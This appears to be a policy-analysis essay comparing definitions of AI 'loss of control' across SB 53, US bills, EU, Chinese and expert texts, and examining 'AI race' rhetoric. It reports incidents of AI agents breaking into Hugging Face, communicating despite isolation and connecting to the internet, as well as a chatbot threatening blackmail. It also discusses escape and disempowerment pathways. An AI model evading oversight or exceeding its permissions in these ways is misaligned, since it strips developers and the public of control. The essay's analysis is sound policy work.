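California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, uses "loss of control" without defining it. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, the phrase first appears among the catastrophic risks that concerned legislators. It appears again in a list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days of discovery. That list includes "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

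An injury as minor as a broken wrist would therefore meet this test. A model that escaped its developer's control for a month without hurting anyone would not meet it, although the incident might have to be reported under another heading. California's separate definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but only where a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Barrett and colleagues cite a different view, that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, even if no injury follows.

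The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, has a nearly identical list of incidents but drops the injury requirement from the entry on loss of control. That entry reads "Loss of control of such model", and the bill's definitions don't explain the phrase.

The widest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate. Under the bill, loss of control occurs when an AI system goes against its instructions or programming, departs from its operators' rules, changes its own safety constraints without authorisation, acts beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

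On its face, the text requires harm to humanity only for the seventh kind of behaviour. A court might take "otherwise" to mean that the first six must harm humanity too, which would narrow the definition a good deal. The AI doesn't have to be powerful, either. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make developers submit models for testing only if training took more than 10^26 operations, but its definition of loss of control applies to any "artificial intelligence system", which can be a single program or tool.

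China's approach is harder to compare. In September 2025 an influential Chinese standards body released version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the new version as showing growing concern about loss of control. China Daily (2025) reports that the framework now includes a governance principle about preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the website of China's internet regulator that the framework's aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He listed national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival as the things to protect.

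That states a purpose but doesn't specify which events count as loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. The ordinary Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), can mean either that a person or machine stops working according to the rules or to people's wishes, or that humans lose their ability to manage it. A faulty lift would fit the first sense even if an engineer could switch it off at once.

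| Text | How capable must the AI be? | How severe must the outcome be? | Can people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose, with advanced abilities to plan, deceive and evade oversight | Varies, up to extinction | Only at extreme cost, or never |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced, "such as AGI" | Not stated | No clear path |
| EU Code of Practice | Among the most advanced models | Significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale | Possibly |
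| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | A death or bodily injury | Not stated |
| *FRONTIER Act* (bill) | More than 10^26 training operations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | No harm needed, except under the seventh clause | Not stated |
| China's framework 2.0, as China Daily describes it | Not stated | Concerns range up to humanity's survival | Not stated |

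As the last column shows, only the two expert documents define "loss of control" as final or nearly so, though many people hear the phrase that way. It isn't necessarily final in other fields either. Stix and colleagues found that in car safety it can mean a vehicle turning away from the driver's intended path, as in a skid, which drivers often recover from. In aviation, it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path.

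### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues concluded that no single definition of loss of control was adequate and proposed three degrees of it instead. They rate each event by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and the standard example is human extinction. The paper bases these degrees on a plot of twelve scenarios from the literature, with economic impact as a proxy for severity. It sets the upper limit of deviation at the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as a national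 one, but warns that none of the boundaries is exact.

"Deviation" is a sensible term because it lets people report a small failure without announcing that they have lost control of AI. But the scale has a gap at the severe end. If humans survived in reasonable comfort but permanently lost any say over their future, the loss would be too permanent to count as "bounded", yet it wouldn't be extinction. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scope because it is too uncertain, so their scale has no clear place for one of the outcomes that people most often fear.

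*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people discuss losing control without first establishing what control is. It defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise does not put anyone in control of the sunrise.

Being in control then requires four things. For example, a water company that lets an AI system run its pumps must be able to choose its own goals and change them later. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, so that someone or something notices dirty water and acts on it. It needs enough capacity to cope with a drought or a burst main. And the goals of its various parts, including the AI, must fit together well enough. If the sensors fail and the AI keeps pumping dirty water, the company has lost control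 of its supply, even though the AI hasn't taken over anything and may be following its instructions exactly.

Under this definition, loss of control doesn't require superintelligence, and no AI has to gain the control that humans lose. Anyone applying it has to specify who has lost control and at what level, because a company can lose control of one product while still controlling its business. The definition is also broad enough to cover losses that don't involve AI, such as a farmer's crop failing in an unexpected frost. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are nothing new, and they mention critics who doubt that humans ever had control to lose.

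### Three events

Hypothetical cases make the differences easier to see. In the first, a shop tells its chatbot never to discuss competitors' products, but the chatbot answers a customer's question about one. Nobody is hurt, and the shop corrects the fault that afternoon.

In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating.

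Finally, imagine permanent human disempowerment. People are alive, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take the power back.

| Definition | Chatbot ignores an instruction | Break-in at Hugging Face | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus | No | Probably not | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Arguably | Yes |
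| California SB 53 | No | Only if it injured someone | Only if it injures someone |
| *FRONTIER Act* (bill) | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the AI is doing what its operators intended |
| China's framework 2.0 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, judging by its stated aims |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation or bounded, depending on the damage | Outside their scope |
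| Chin and colleagues | A small loss, for the shop | A larger loss, for the two companies | A loss for humanity |

The definitions differ most on the break-in. For a time the agents were plainly doing things that nobody had authorised, which meets the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition. The episode doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without apparent extreme cost and was releasing new models again within months. The Singapore wording applies only if at some point there was no clear path to regaining control, and nothing in the general account of the episode suggests that this happened.

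It is less certain whether the break-in counts as loss of control for the EU. OpenAI evidently could not reliably direct these agents during the break-in. But the *Safety & Security Chapter* describes loss of control as a risk that companies must assess, so it is better to treat the break-in as evidence that a model poses this risk than to decide whether the event itself was loss of control. The evidence is strong because the agents were acting on another company's real computers.

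Reports of the episode describe intrusions into computers. If nobody was physically hurt, it was not a "loss of control" incident under California's SB 53. It could still be reportable, because the law also lists cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to elicit that behaviour are exempt, but the exemption may not apply here because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception. Investigators would have to establish whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the relevant way.

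A peaceful and permanent transfer of power from humans to AI would not meet the injury test in SB 53. It might not be a catastrophic risk under the law either, because that requires a single incident that causes deaths, serious injuries or property damage, and a gradual transfer has no such incident. The injury test is reasonable for a reporting duty, since officials can check whether someone was injured, but the law's use of "loss of control" therefore leaves out much of what worried Turing.

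### Common or remote

These different definitions change how likely loss of control seems. Suppose a company's chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day and breaks one of its operator's rules in one of every 10,000. Read literally, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would count 10,000 loss-of-control scenarios a day. None of these would count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and by that definition loss of control might never have happened anywhere.

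The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is supposed to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control. If one broken rule counts as loss of control, the likelihood for any widely used model is close to 100 per cent, and officials could not use the figure to tell which models are dangerous. They would have to record severity separately.

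Some apparent disagreements between experts may come from different definitions of "loss of control". Stuart Russell counts the July break-in as a loss of control, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a hypothesised scenario. Both could be right, since operators could have failed to control their agents without anyone yet having faced a system that was extremely costly or impossible to bring back under control. A reader who sees only the headlines would think one side must be mistaken.

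The ambiguity also makes it easy to mislead people, deliberately or not. A campaigner can use the wide definition to show that loss of control happens every day and the narrow one to show that it could end in extinction. Each statement may be true, but together they suggest that these everyday events could cause extinction. Conversely, after a serious failure, a company can deny that there was any loss of control, meaning only that it regained control of its systems.

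A wide definition is useful for early warning, though, because a definition limited to cases where control cannot be recovered would identify the problem too late to act. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date" and said that it covers a very wide spectrum. A chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically counts. The Institute for Security and Technology, which *Signals in the Noise* cites, tries to accommodate both wide and narrow definitions with warning levels from 0 to 5.

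Stix and colleagues have the opposite worry, that if people use "loss of control" for minor failures, they may come to dismiss the term and ignore a serious warning. Calling minor failures "deviations" would help, as would stating which system did what, who was unable to stop it, and for how long.

Grading events on a scale implies that small failures are early stages of large ones. Some may be. An agent that disables its monitoring to finish a coding task is using one of the abilities that a catastrophic scenario would need, but a shop's chatbot that mentions a competitor probably isn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, and concludes that it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. To show that they do, researchers would need evidence, beyond a higher count of incidents,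 that the causes of the small failures also operate in more capable systems and that the usual remedies stop working.

### Giving up control on purpose

All of these definitions were written mainly with accidents or disobedient machines in mind. In November 2026, however, AI leaders argued about whether people should ever deliberately hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning over life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

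Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. The exchange is poor evidence of what any of these companies would do, since all three are competitors and none of their leaders would gain by publicly defending the surrender of human control.

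Some of the official wording fits poorly when an AI system governs because its operators told it to. Such a system is not breaking a rule, exceeding its scope or evading oversight, so the first six clauses of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related case, *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that human control weakens. But its section on loss of control is about *active* cases, where AI systems undermine control themselves. The EU wording covers this case better, because it depends on whether humans can still direct, modify or shut down the model, regardless of why they stopped doing so.

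Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. The definition from Chin and colleagues helps explain why this difference matters. A passenger in a driverless car has given up the steering but still chooses the destination and can change it mid-trip. Someone who lets the AI choose every destination has given up more, but has not lost control for good as long as they can still change their mind. A country that had handed its courts or budget to an AI system could vote to take them back, but the vote would achieve little if nobody still knew how to run them or the system's operators couldn't switch it off.

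## Do the phrases presuppose that rapid progress is dangerous?

Neither "AI race" nor "loss of control" presupposes that rapid progress is dangerous. Brian Mast wants America to win the AI race, and Niall Ferguson fears where it is heading, but both call it a race. If the word presupposed danger, Mast would be conceding Ferguson's point every time he used it, and he isn't. Both phrases presuppose other things, and adding an adjective can make them presuppose danger too.

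### What a sentence takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals". The sentence entails that China is not stockpiling metals now, meaning that this must be true if the sentence is true. It also presupposes, or takes for granted, that China used to stockpile metals.

To tell the two apart, linguists negate the sentence, turn it into a question or put it after "if", and check which inferences remain. Someone who asks "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" leaves open what China is doing now but takes for granted that it used to stockpile them. It helps to try several forms, because some inferences remain in one and not another. Someone who says that a pie is tasty, or that it isn't, has presumably tried it, while someone who asks "Is the pie tasty?" probably hasn't.

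A connotation is weaker than either, because it is an association that a speaker can disown without contradiction. "She is ambitious" can sound like a criticism, but the speaker can add "and I admire her for it". Speakers can't disown the presuppositions of a plain statement in this way. For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals, but it never stockpiled any" contradicts itself.

Presuppositions matter in politics because listeners often absorb them without noticing. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that people, rather than sentences, presuppose things, and that speakers rely on a common ground, meaning what everyone in the conversation accepts. If a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the airport, and you didn't know she had a sister, you add that fact to the common ground and carry on. Stalnaker and the linguist Lauri Karttunen both described this adjustment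 in 1974, and the philosopher David Lewis named it "accommodation" in 1979.

Listeners usually accommodate a presupposition only if the new information is uncontroversial and unremarkable. If your colleague said she had to collect her giraffe, you would ask about it. Researchers disagree about how automatic accommodation is. According to Kissine and Pantazi's *Pragmatic Accommodation*, a tradition in social psychology suggests that people accommodate presuppositions automatically, even false ones, while recent experiments suggest that accommodation depends on the kind of expression used. If the recent experiments are right, and controversy matters too, a passing mention of "the AI race" will meet less resistance in Congress, where both parties already talk this way, than among the phrase's critics.

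The existence of a race can easily go unexamined. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public broadly shares the administration's view that the country is in a race for AI dominance. Researchers asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and how concerned they would be if China led instead. On each question, 72 per cent gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. But neither question was about whether there was a race, and people can want their country to lead the world in a field such as cancer treatment without believing that it is in a race.

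### Testing "the AI race"

Here are four forms of a typical sentence:

- The US is winning the AI race.
- The US is not winning the AI race.
- Is the US winning the AI race?
- If the US is winning the AI race, it can afford to sell more chips.

Only the first entails that the United States is ahead. All four take for granted that there is a contest in AI that someone can win. The word "the" also implies that there is only one such contest. That claim needs an argument, since Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides listed many separate competitions with different leaders.

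A critic can still reject the presupposition by saying "The US isn't winning the AI race, because there is no AI race". This is coherent because speakers can cancel a presupposition inside a denial. But the critic has to interrupt a conversation about who is ahead. Someone who answers "No, China is winning" has accepted that there is a race.

None of the four sentences presupposes danger. "It is a race and nobody is at risk" may be false of AI, but it isn't a contradiction. It would be true of two bakeries hurrying to open first, so "race" doesn't entail danger. The word doesn't presuppose danger either, because then the sentence would sound as odd as saying that China has stopped doing something it never did.

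The word "race" doesn't imply any particular speed, either. Racers try to be faster than each other, and slow competitors can race too. "Race" does suggest that speed is desirable, because people usually race for something they want, but this is only a connotation, since people can also race towards something harmful. If the bare phrase "AI race" favours either side of the argument about speed, it slightly favours those who want to hurry.

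A speaker may presuppose something that the phrase itself does not. At a conference on AI safety, a speaker who mentions "the AI race" may well take it for granted that the race is dangerous, because most of the audience thinks so. A defence contractor can use the same phrase with investors without assuming any danger. Stalnaker's view accounts for this difference, which is a reason not to infer someone's opinion of the risks from the phrase alone.

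Speakers can also leave the existence of a race open to debate. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying "We believe we're in an AI race". Sacks states the race as a belief, so a listener can reply that he is mistaken.

### "Arms race" and "out-of-control race"

Commentators readily move from "race" to "arms race". When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, The Hill quoted an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities: "It's an AI arms race". In the strict sense, an arms race entails a military build-up. "It is an arms race and nobody is at risk" sounds strange, but a firm believer in nuclear deterrence could say it without contradiction, reasoning that neither side would dare to attack.

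"Arms race" brings to mind dangers, mainly war and defeat by a rival, and fear of defeat is a reason to build faster. The phrase is therefore more alarming than "race" but not much closer to a warning about AI progress itself. When people apply it loosely to chatbots and office software, it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is building weapons.

"Dangerous race" does presuppose danger, but only because of the added adjective and its position before the noun. "The AI race is dangerous" is an assertion that a listener can dispute. "We should step back from the dangerous race" takes the danger for granted, and so does "We should not step back from the dangerous race". An opponent who wants to keep going therefore has to object to the adjective as well as the proposal.

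"Out-of-control race" works in a similar way, but its meaning is less definite. It implies that nobody is managing the competition, which is not quite the same as saying that it is fast, since a building project's costs can get out of control over ten years. It also refers to control over the competing companies, which could be unable to stop competing even if all the AI systems they were building were perfectly obedient.

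### Testing "loss of control"

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company has lost control of its AI model. The company may deny that it has lost control, a reader may ask whether it has, and a lawyer may say that if it has, it must tell the regulator. All four take for granted that the company once had control, but only the newspaper's sentence entails that it lacks control now. "Lose" resembles "stop" in this respect.

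In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee answers "no", because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". His "no" cancels the presupposition that we had control, just as a critic can deny that anyone is winning the AI race because there is no race.

Lee argues that technology develops more through evolution than through human design. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats. Badly made boats sank and nobody copied them, so the sea did much to shape their design. Lee thinks programmers likewise introduce variations, while existing tools, users and the surrounding culture do much to determine which ones spread. He also asks who "we" are, and calls it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything.

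This is a good objection to the claim that humanity is losing control of technology, but a much weaker one to claims about a particular model. If a developer could shut down a model on Monday but not on Tuesday, it has lost some control over that model, even if it never had much influence over the course of technology.

Lee also thinks people can nudge technology through incentives and penalties, as gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. So even on his account, people would be worse off if AI systems made that impossible. His later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), asks to what extent humans control the development of technology, which is easier to investigate than whether they do. "Loss of control" presupposes earlier control. It is usually safe to assume that a developer had control of its model, but doubtful that humanity had control of its future.

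### Is losing control always bad?

"Loss of control" nearly always sounds like bad news, but the badness is a strong connotation rather than part of the phrase's meaning. People may welcome the news that a dictator has lost control of his army, and the sentence "The company lost control of its model, and it was for the best" is odd but not contradictory.

As Chin and colleagues recount, the philosopher Sven Nyholm in 2022 questioned the usual assumption that control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people often isn't, and slavery is the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, or even closely resembled one, complete control over it might be wrong as well. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but he thinks complete control over a very humanlike robot could still be objectionable because of what it would represent.

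Nyholm also accepts that lacking control over such a robot might be unsafe. His argument shows that control can have a moral downside, but people may still have good reason to keep it. In a reply that Chin and colleagues also cite, Vacek argues that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. Neither view makes it reassuring to hear that engineers can't shut down a dangerous system. But both are reasons to judge a loss of control by what people lost control of and what happened next, since the phrase alone doesn't settle whether the loss was bad.

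### How fast must the loss be?

The phrase "loss of control" doesn't specify a speed, since it can describe a driver losing control of a car in a second or an empire losing control of a province over a century. Barrett and colleagues describe pathways to loss of control that range from a rapid escape, in which an AI copies itself out of its developer's systems, to gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a section called "Gradual loss of control", a title that would be a contradiction if the phrase meant something sudden. The section describes a pathway in which AI takes over so much paid work that people can no longer afford basic necessities.

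*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a gradual loss of control. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, workers would earn much less and so have less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profited from the change could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

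In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control without any AI system rebelling or seizing anything, and without a sudden jump in ability. People might even become richer for a time while their influence shrank. Someone who accepts this argument can fear a permanent loss of control without thinking that rapid progress is the main problem. But incremental change can still be fast, and Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could develop faster than regulators can adapt, so speed could make matters worse.

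Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would check it, as if societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects political conflict to change the course of events. That is a reason to think gradual disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't affect the meaning of "loss of control", which can include a gradual loss as long as one is conceivable.

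"Loss of control" presupposes earlier control and strongly suggests that losing it is bad. It does not presuppose that rapid progress is dangerous, because it leaves open whether rapid progress would cause the loss.

### Three documents

Writers rarely use either phrase alone, so it helps to look at both in real documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out how the United States should win the AI race. CSET notes that loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice.

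| Words | What they assert | What they take for granted | What they merely suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" | Nothing on their own; the main clause asserts that adequate planning isn't happening | AI labs are in a race that nobody is managing | Haste and danger |
| Letter: "the dangerous race" | A pause would mean stepping back from it | There is such a race, and it is dangerous | Stepping back would be prudent |
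| Letter: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | Nothing, because it is a question | We control our civilisation now | The answer is no |
| Plan: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" | The race exists, and dominance is its aim | Nothing controversial | There is no time to waste |
| Plan: "Winning the AI race will usher in a new golden age" | Victory will bring great benefits | There is one AI race, and someone can win it | Losing would mean missing the golden age |
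| Code: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | This is what the Code means by loss of control | Humans have that ability to begin with | A sudden and serious failure |

The letter introduces the race in a clause beginning "even though", which treats it as something readers already know. Asking whether planning is really absent "even though" labs are in an out-of-control race still presupposes the race. However, the letter states the danger openly before relying on it. Its first sentence asserts that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity" and cites research, so readers have a chance to disagree before they reach the phrase "the dangerous race".

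The letter's question about civilisation suggests a bad outcome partly through the word "risk", which people normally use only for outcomes they don't want. The question also depends on a distinction between control of AI systems and control of civilisation. The letter has already said that nobody can "reliably control" the systems that labs are building. If so, people can't lose reliable control of those systems. They can only lose control of civilisation, and Lee doubts that anyone has that control.

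Like the letter, the Action Plan first asserts that there is a race and then takes it for granted. To support the assertion, its introduction says that America must win this race "just like we won the space race". The comparison suggests that the AI race has a finish line and that winning will be as glorious as landing on the Moon. The introduction uses "dangerous" only to describe the Biden administration's actions on AI. It also mentions misuse, theft and "unforeseen risks from AI", but as matters to prevent or monitor along the way. It presents regulation, rather than speed, as the main threat to success.

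Both sides also use "race" as a verb. In a quotation at the front of the plan, President Trump begins a sentence with "As our global competitors race to exploit these technologies" and concludes that America needs unchallenged dominance. A 2026 declaration on the Future of Life Institute's website opens with "As companies race to deploy AI" and calls for technology that serves people rather than replacing them. In both cases, "as" makes the racing a background assumption, although "race" can simply mean "hurry", without implying a winner. The quotation and the declaration share this presupposition, but their conclusions are nearly opposite.

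Read literally, the EU's definition doesn't cover a model that was impossible to direct from its first day, because humans can't lose an ability they never had. It would be perverse for a company to claim an exemption on those grounds, but "lacking the ability" would have avoided the problem. The Code also suggests that "loss of control" doesn't imply speed. Its list of features that can contribute to a systemic risk includes "high velocity", meaning that the risk can materialise rapidly. That entry would add nothing for loss of control if the phrase already meant something fast.

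### Do readers care about the logic?

Newspaper readers don't negate sentences to work out what they presuppose. A reader who sees "AI arms race" may think of missiles, and one who sees "loss of control" may think of a film about killer robots, whatever the words entail. Jedlička gives this objection some support. He argues that reactions to AI will depend on how people interpret it as well as on its objective effects, and he cites bank runs as an example. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

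The objection is right that these phrases influence readers, and a writer who knows that readers will hear a threat can't excuse a misleading phrase by pointing out that it doesn't presuppose one. But the tests show what a speaker has committed to, not how readers will react. It is unfair to treat Mast's use of "race" as an admission that AI is dangerous, though it is reasonable to ask him for evidence that there is a race and that someone can win it.

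Readers' associations also vary too much to settle the question. "Race" may remind one reader of a school sports day, another of the Cold War, and a third only of the need to hurry. Experiments can measure which reaction is most common, and the distinctions above help in designing them. For example, a researcher who compares "the AI race" with "the dangerous AI race" has changed the tone and also added a claim about danger, so any difference in answers might come from either.

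The bank run is also a reason to take presuppositions seriously. The customers act on a belief about the bank, which they could have picked up as easily from a question such as "When did the bank run out of money?" as from a frightening word. Similarly, an official who would dismiss a lurid warning about China may still absorb the idea that there is one race and that someone will win it.

An association can also become part of a phrase's meaning. If people used "loss of control" only for permanent disasters, the phrase would eventually stop covering temporary failures. Some expert definitions already require the loss to be nearly or completely irreversible, but a reader can't assume that a newspaper or statute uses the phrase this way. Speed has not become part of the meaning, since researchers still write about "gradual loss of control" without needing to explain the phrase.

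## How can a race be a reason both to speed up and to slow down?

In the American debate, people cite the AI race to argue for deregulation, for keeping chips from China, for agreed limits on AI and for a complete stop. Some critics deny that there is a race, but even if there is one, that alone doesn't show whether to speed up or slow down. Each of the four arguments needs different additional premises to reach its conclusion.

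### Two arguments for staying ahead

The Trump administration's case in its AI Action Plan runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a race between the United States and China to lead the world in AI.
2. The winner will gain enormously, and the loser will suffer for losing.
3. Much regulation slows American developers and does little to make anyone safer.
4. So the government should clear that regulation away and let them win.

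This argument differs from the others in claiming that regulation adds little safety. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", but hardly anyone defends unnecessary barriers, and the disagreement is about which barriers are unnecessary. A test that delays every new model by two months is wasteful if the models are harmless, but worth the delay if it catches one that would have escaped its developer's control. So someone who wants America to win as badly as the administration does can still favour the test.

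Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants America to stay ahead, but partly so that it can afford to slow down:

1. There is a race to build very powerful AI.
2. Making such AI safe takes time.
3. The leader can afford that time only if its lead is longer than the delay.
4. Keeping advanced chips from China makes America's lead longer.
5. So the United States should withhold the chips, stay ahead and spend part of its lead on safety.

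Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024. He wrote that a "healthy lead" would let America "cash in" some of it for extra work on aligning AI with human aims, and that Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

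This argument works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models consistently ranked behind American ones in evaluations over the past year, but people kept describing China as catching up. If no lead ever feels big enough to allow a slowdown, the policy produces a lead but no extra safety. Qian adds that one way to widen the lead is to use AI to build better AI, which Amodei wants companies to delay.

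Rendall and colleagues doubt other steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without doing America more harm than it could bear. The plan also needs an American government that cares about safety, and they think the present one has shown little concern for it. Finally, a monopoly on superintelligence could protect the United States from a foreign dictator but also empower a domestic one.

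### The race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, competitors lower their safety standards because each fears that another will overtake it. This can happen even if none of them is reckless. Suppose two companies each plan to spend six months testing a new model. One cuts the testing to four months to release first. The other would have preferred six months but also cuts to four. Both models have then had less testing, and neither company has gained on the other.

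Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI. Building AGI is faster and easier without regard to safety, so a race leaves less time and money for safety research. Racers also have reason to keep secrets, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may set the risk for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

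*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an early mathematical model of the problem, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. One surprising result is that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because it increases the temptation to skimp on safety.

Anthropic's safety policy is a recent example of this pressure. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. According to a critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause does not make the world safer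 while the rest of the industry speeds ahead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a critic's list of complaints that includes another remark from the company, "you can't do safety from second place". A company caught in a race to the bottom would reason this way, but a company could also use this reasoning to excuse a decision it had made for money.

Amodei believes competition can also raise standards, and calls this a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Both effects could be real. A practice that attracts staff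 may well spread this way, but a delay of several months, which loses customers, is much less likely to.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September 2026 after an internal model managed to connect to the internet. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. So companies can resist competitive pressure, but these were delays of weeks, and OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively.

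### Agreeing on limits

If slowing down alone is costly, competitors could slow down together:

1. There is a race.
2. A competitor that slows down alone falls behind, so each takes more risk than it would like.
3. If AI escapes human control, everyone suffers, including the winner.
4. The competitors can agree on limits and rely on one another to keep them.
5. So they should agree on limits and go on building AI within them.

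A race can be a reason to speed up or to slow down, depending on whether rivals can rely on one another. Someone who thinks they can't may accept the rest of the case for slowing down and still, regretfully, keep racing.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States and China to cooperate. They recognise that a ban on dangerous development would be hard to verify, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They argue that joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. A country can share a technique for controlling AI without trusting its rival to stop development.

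On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits for AI companies in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep developing AI and to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people. Companies would raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they also argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

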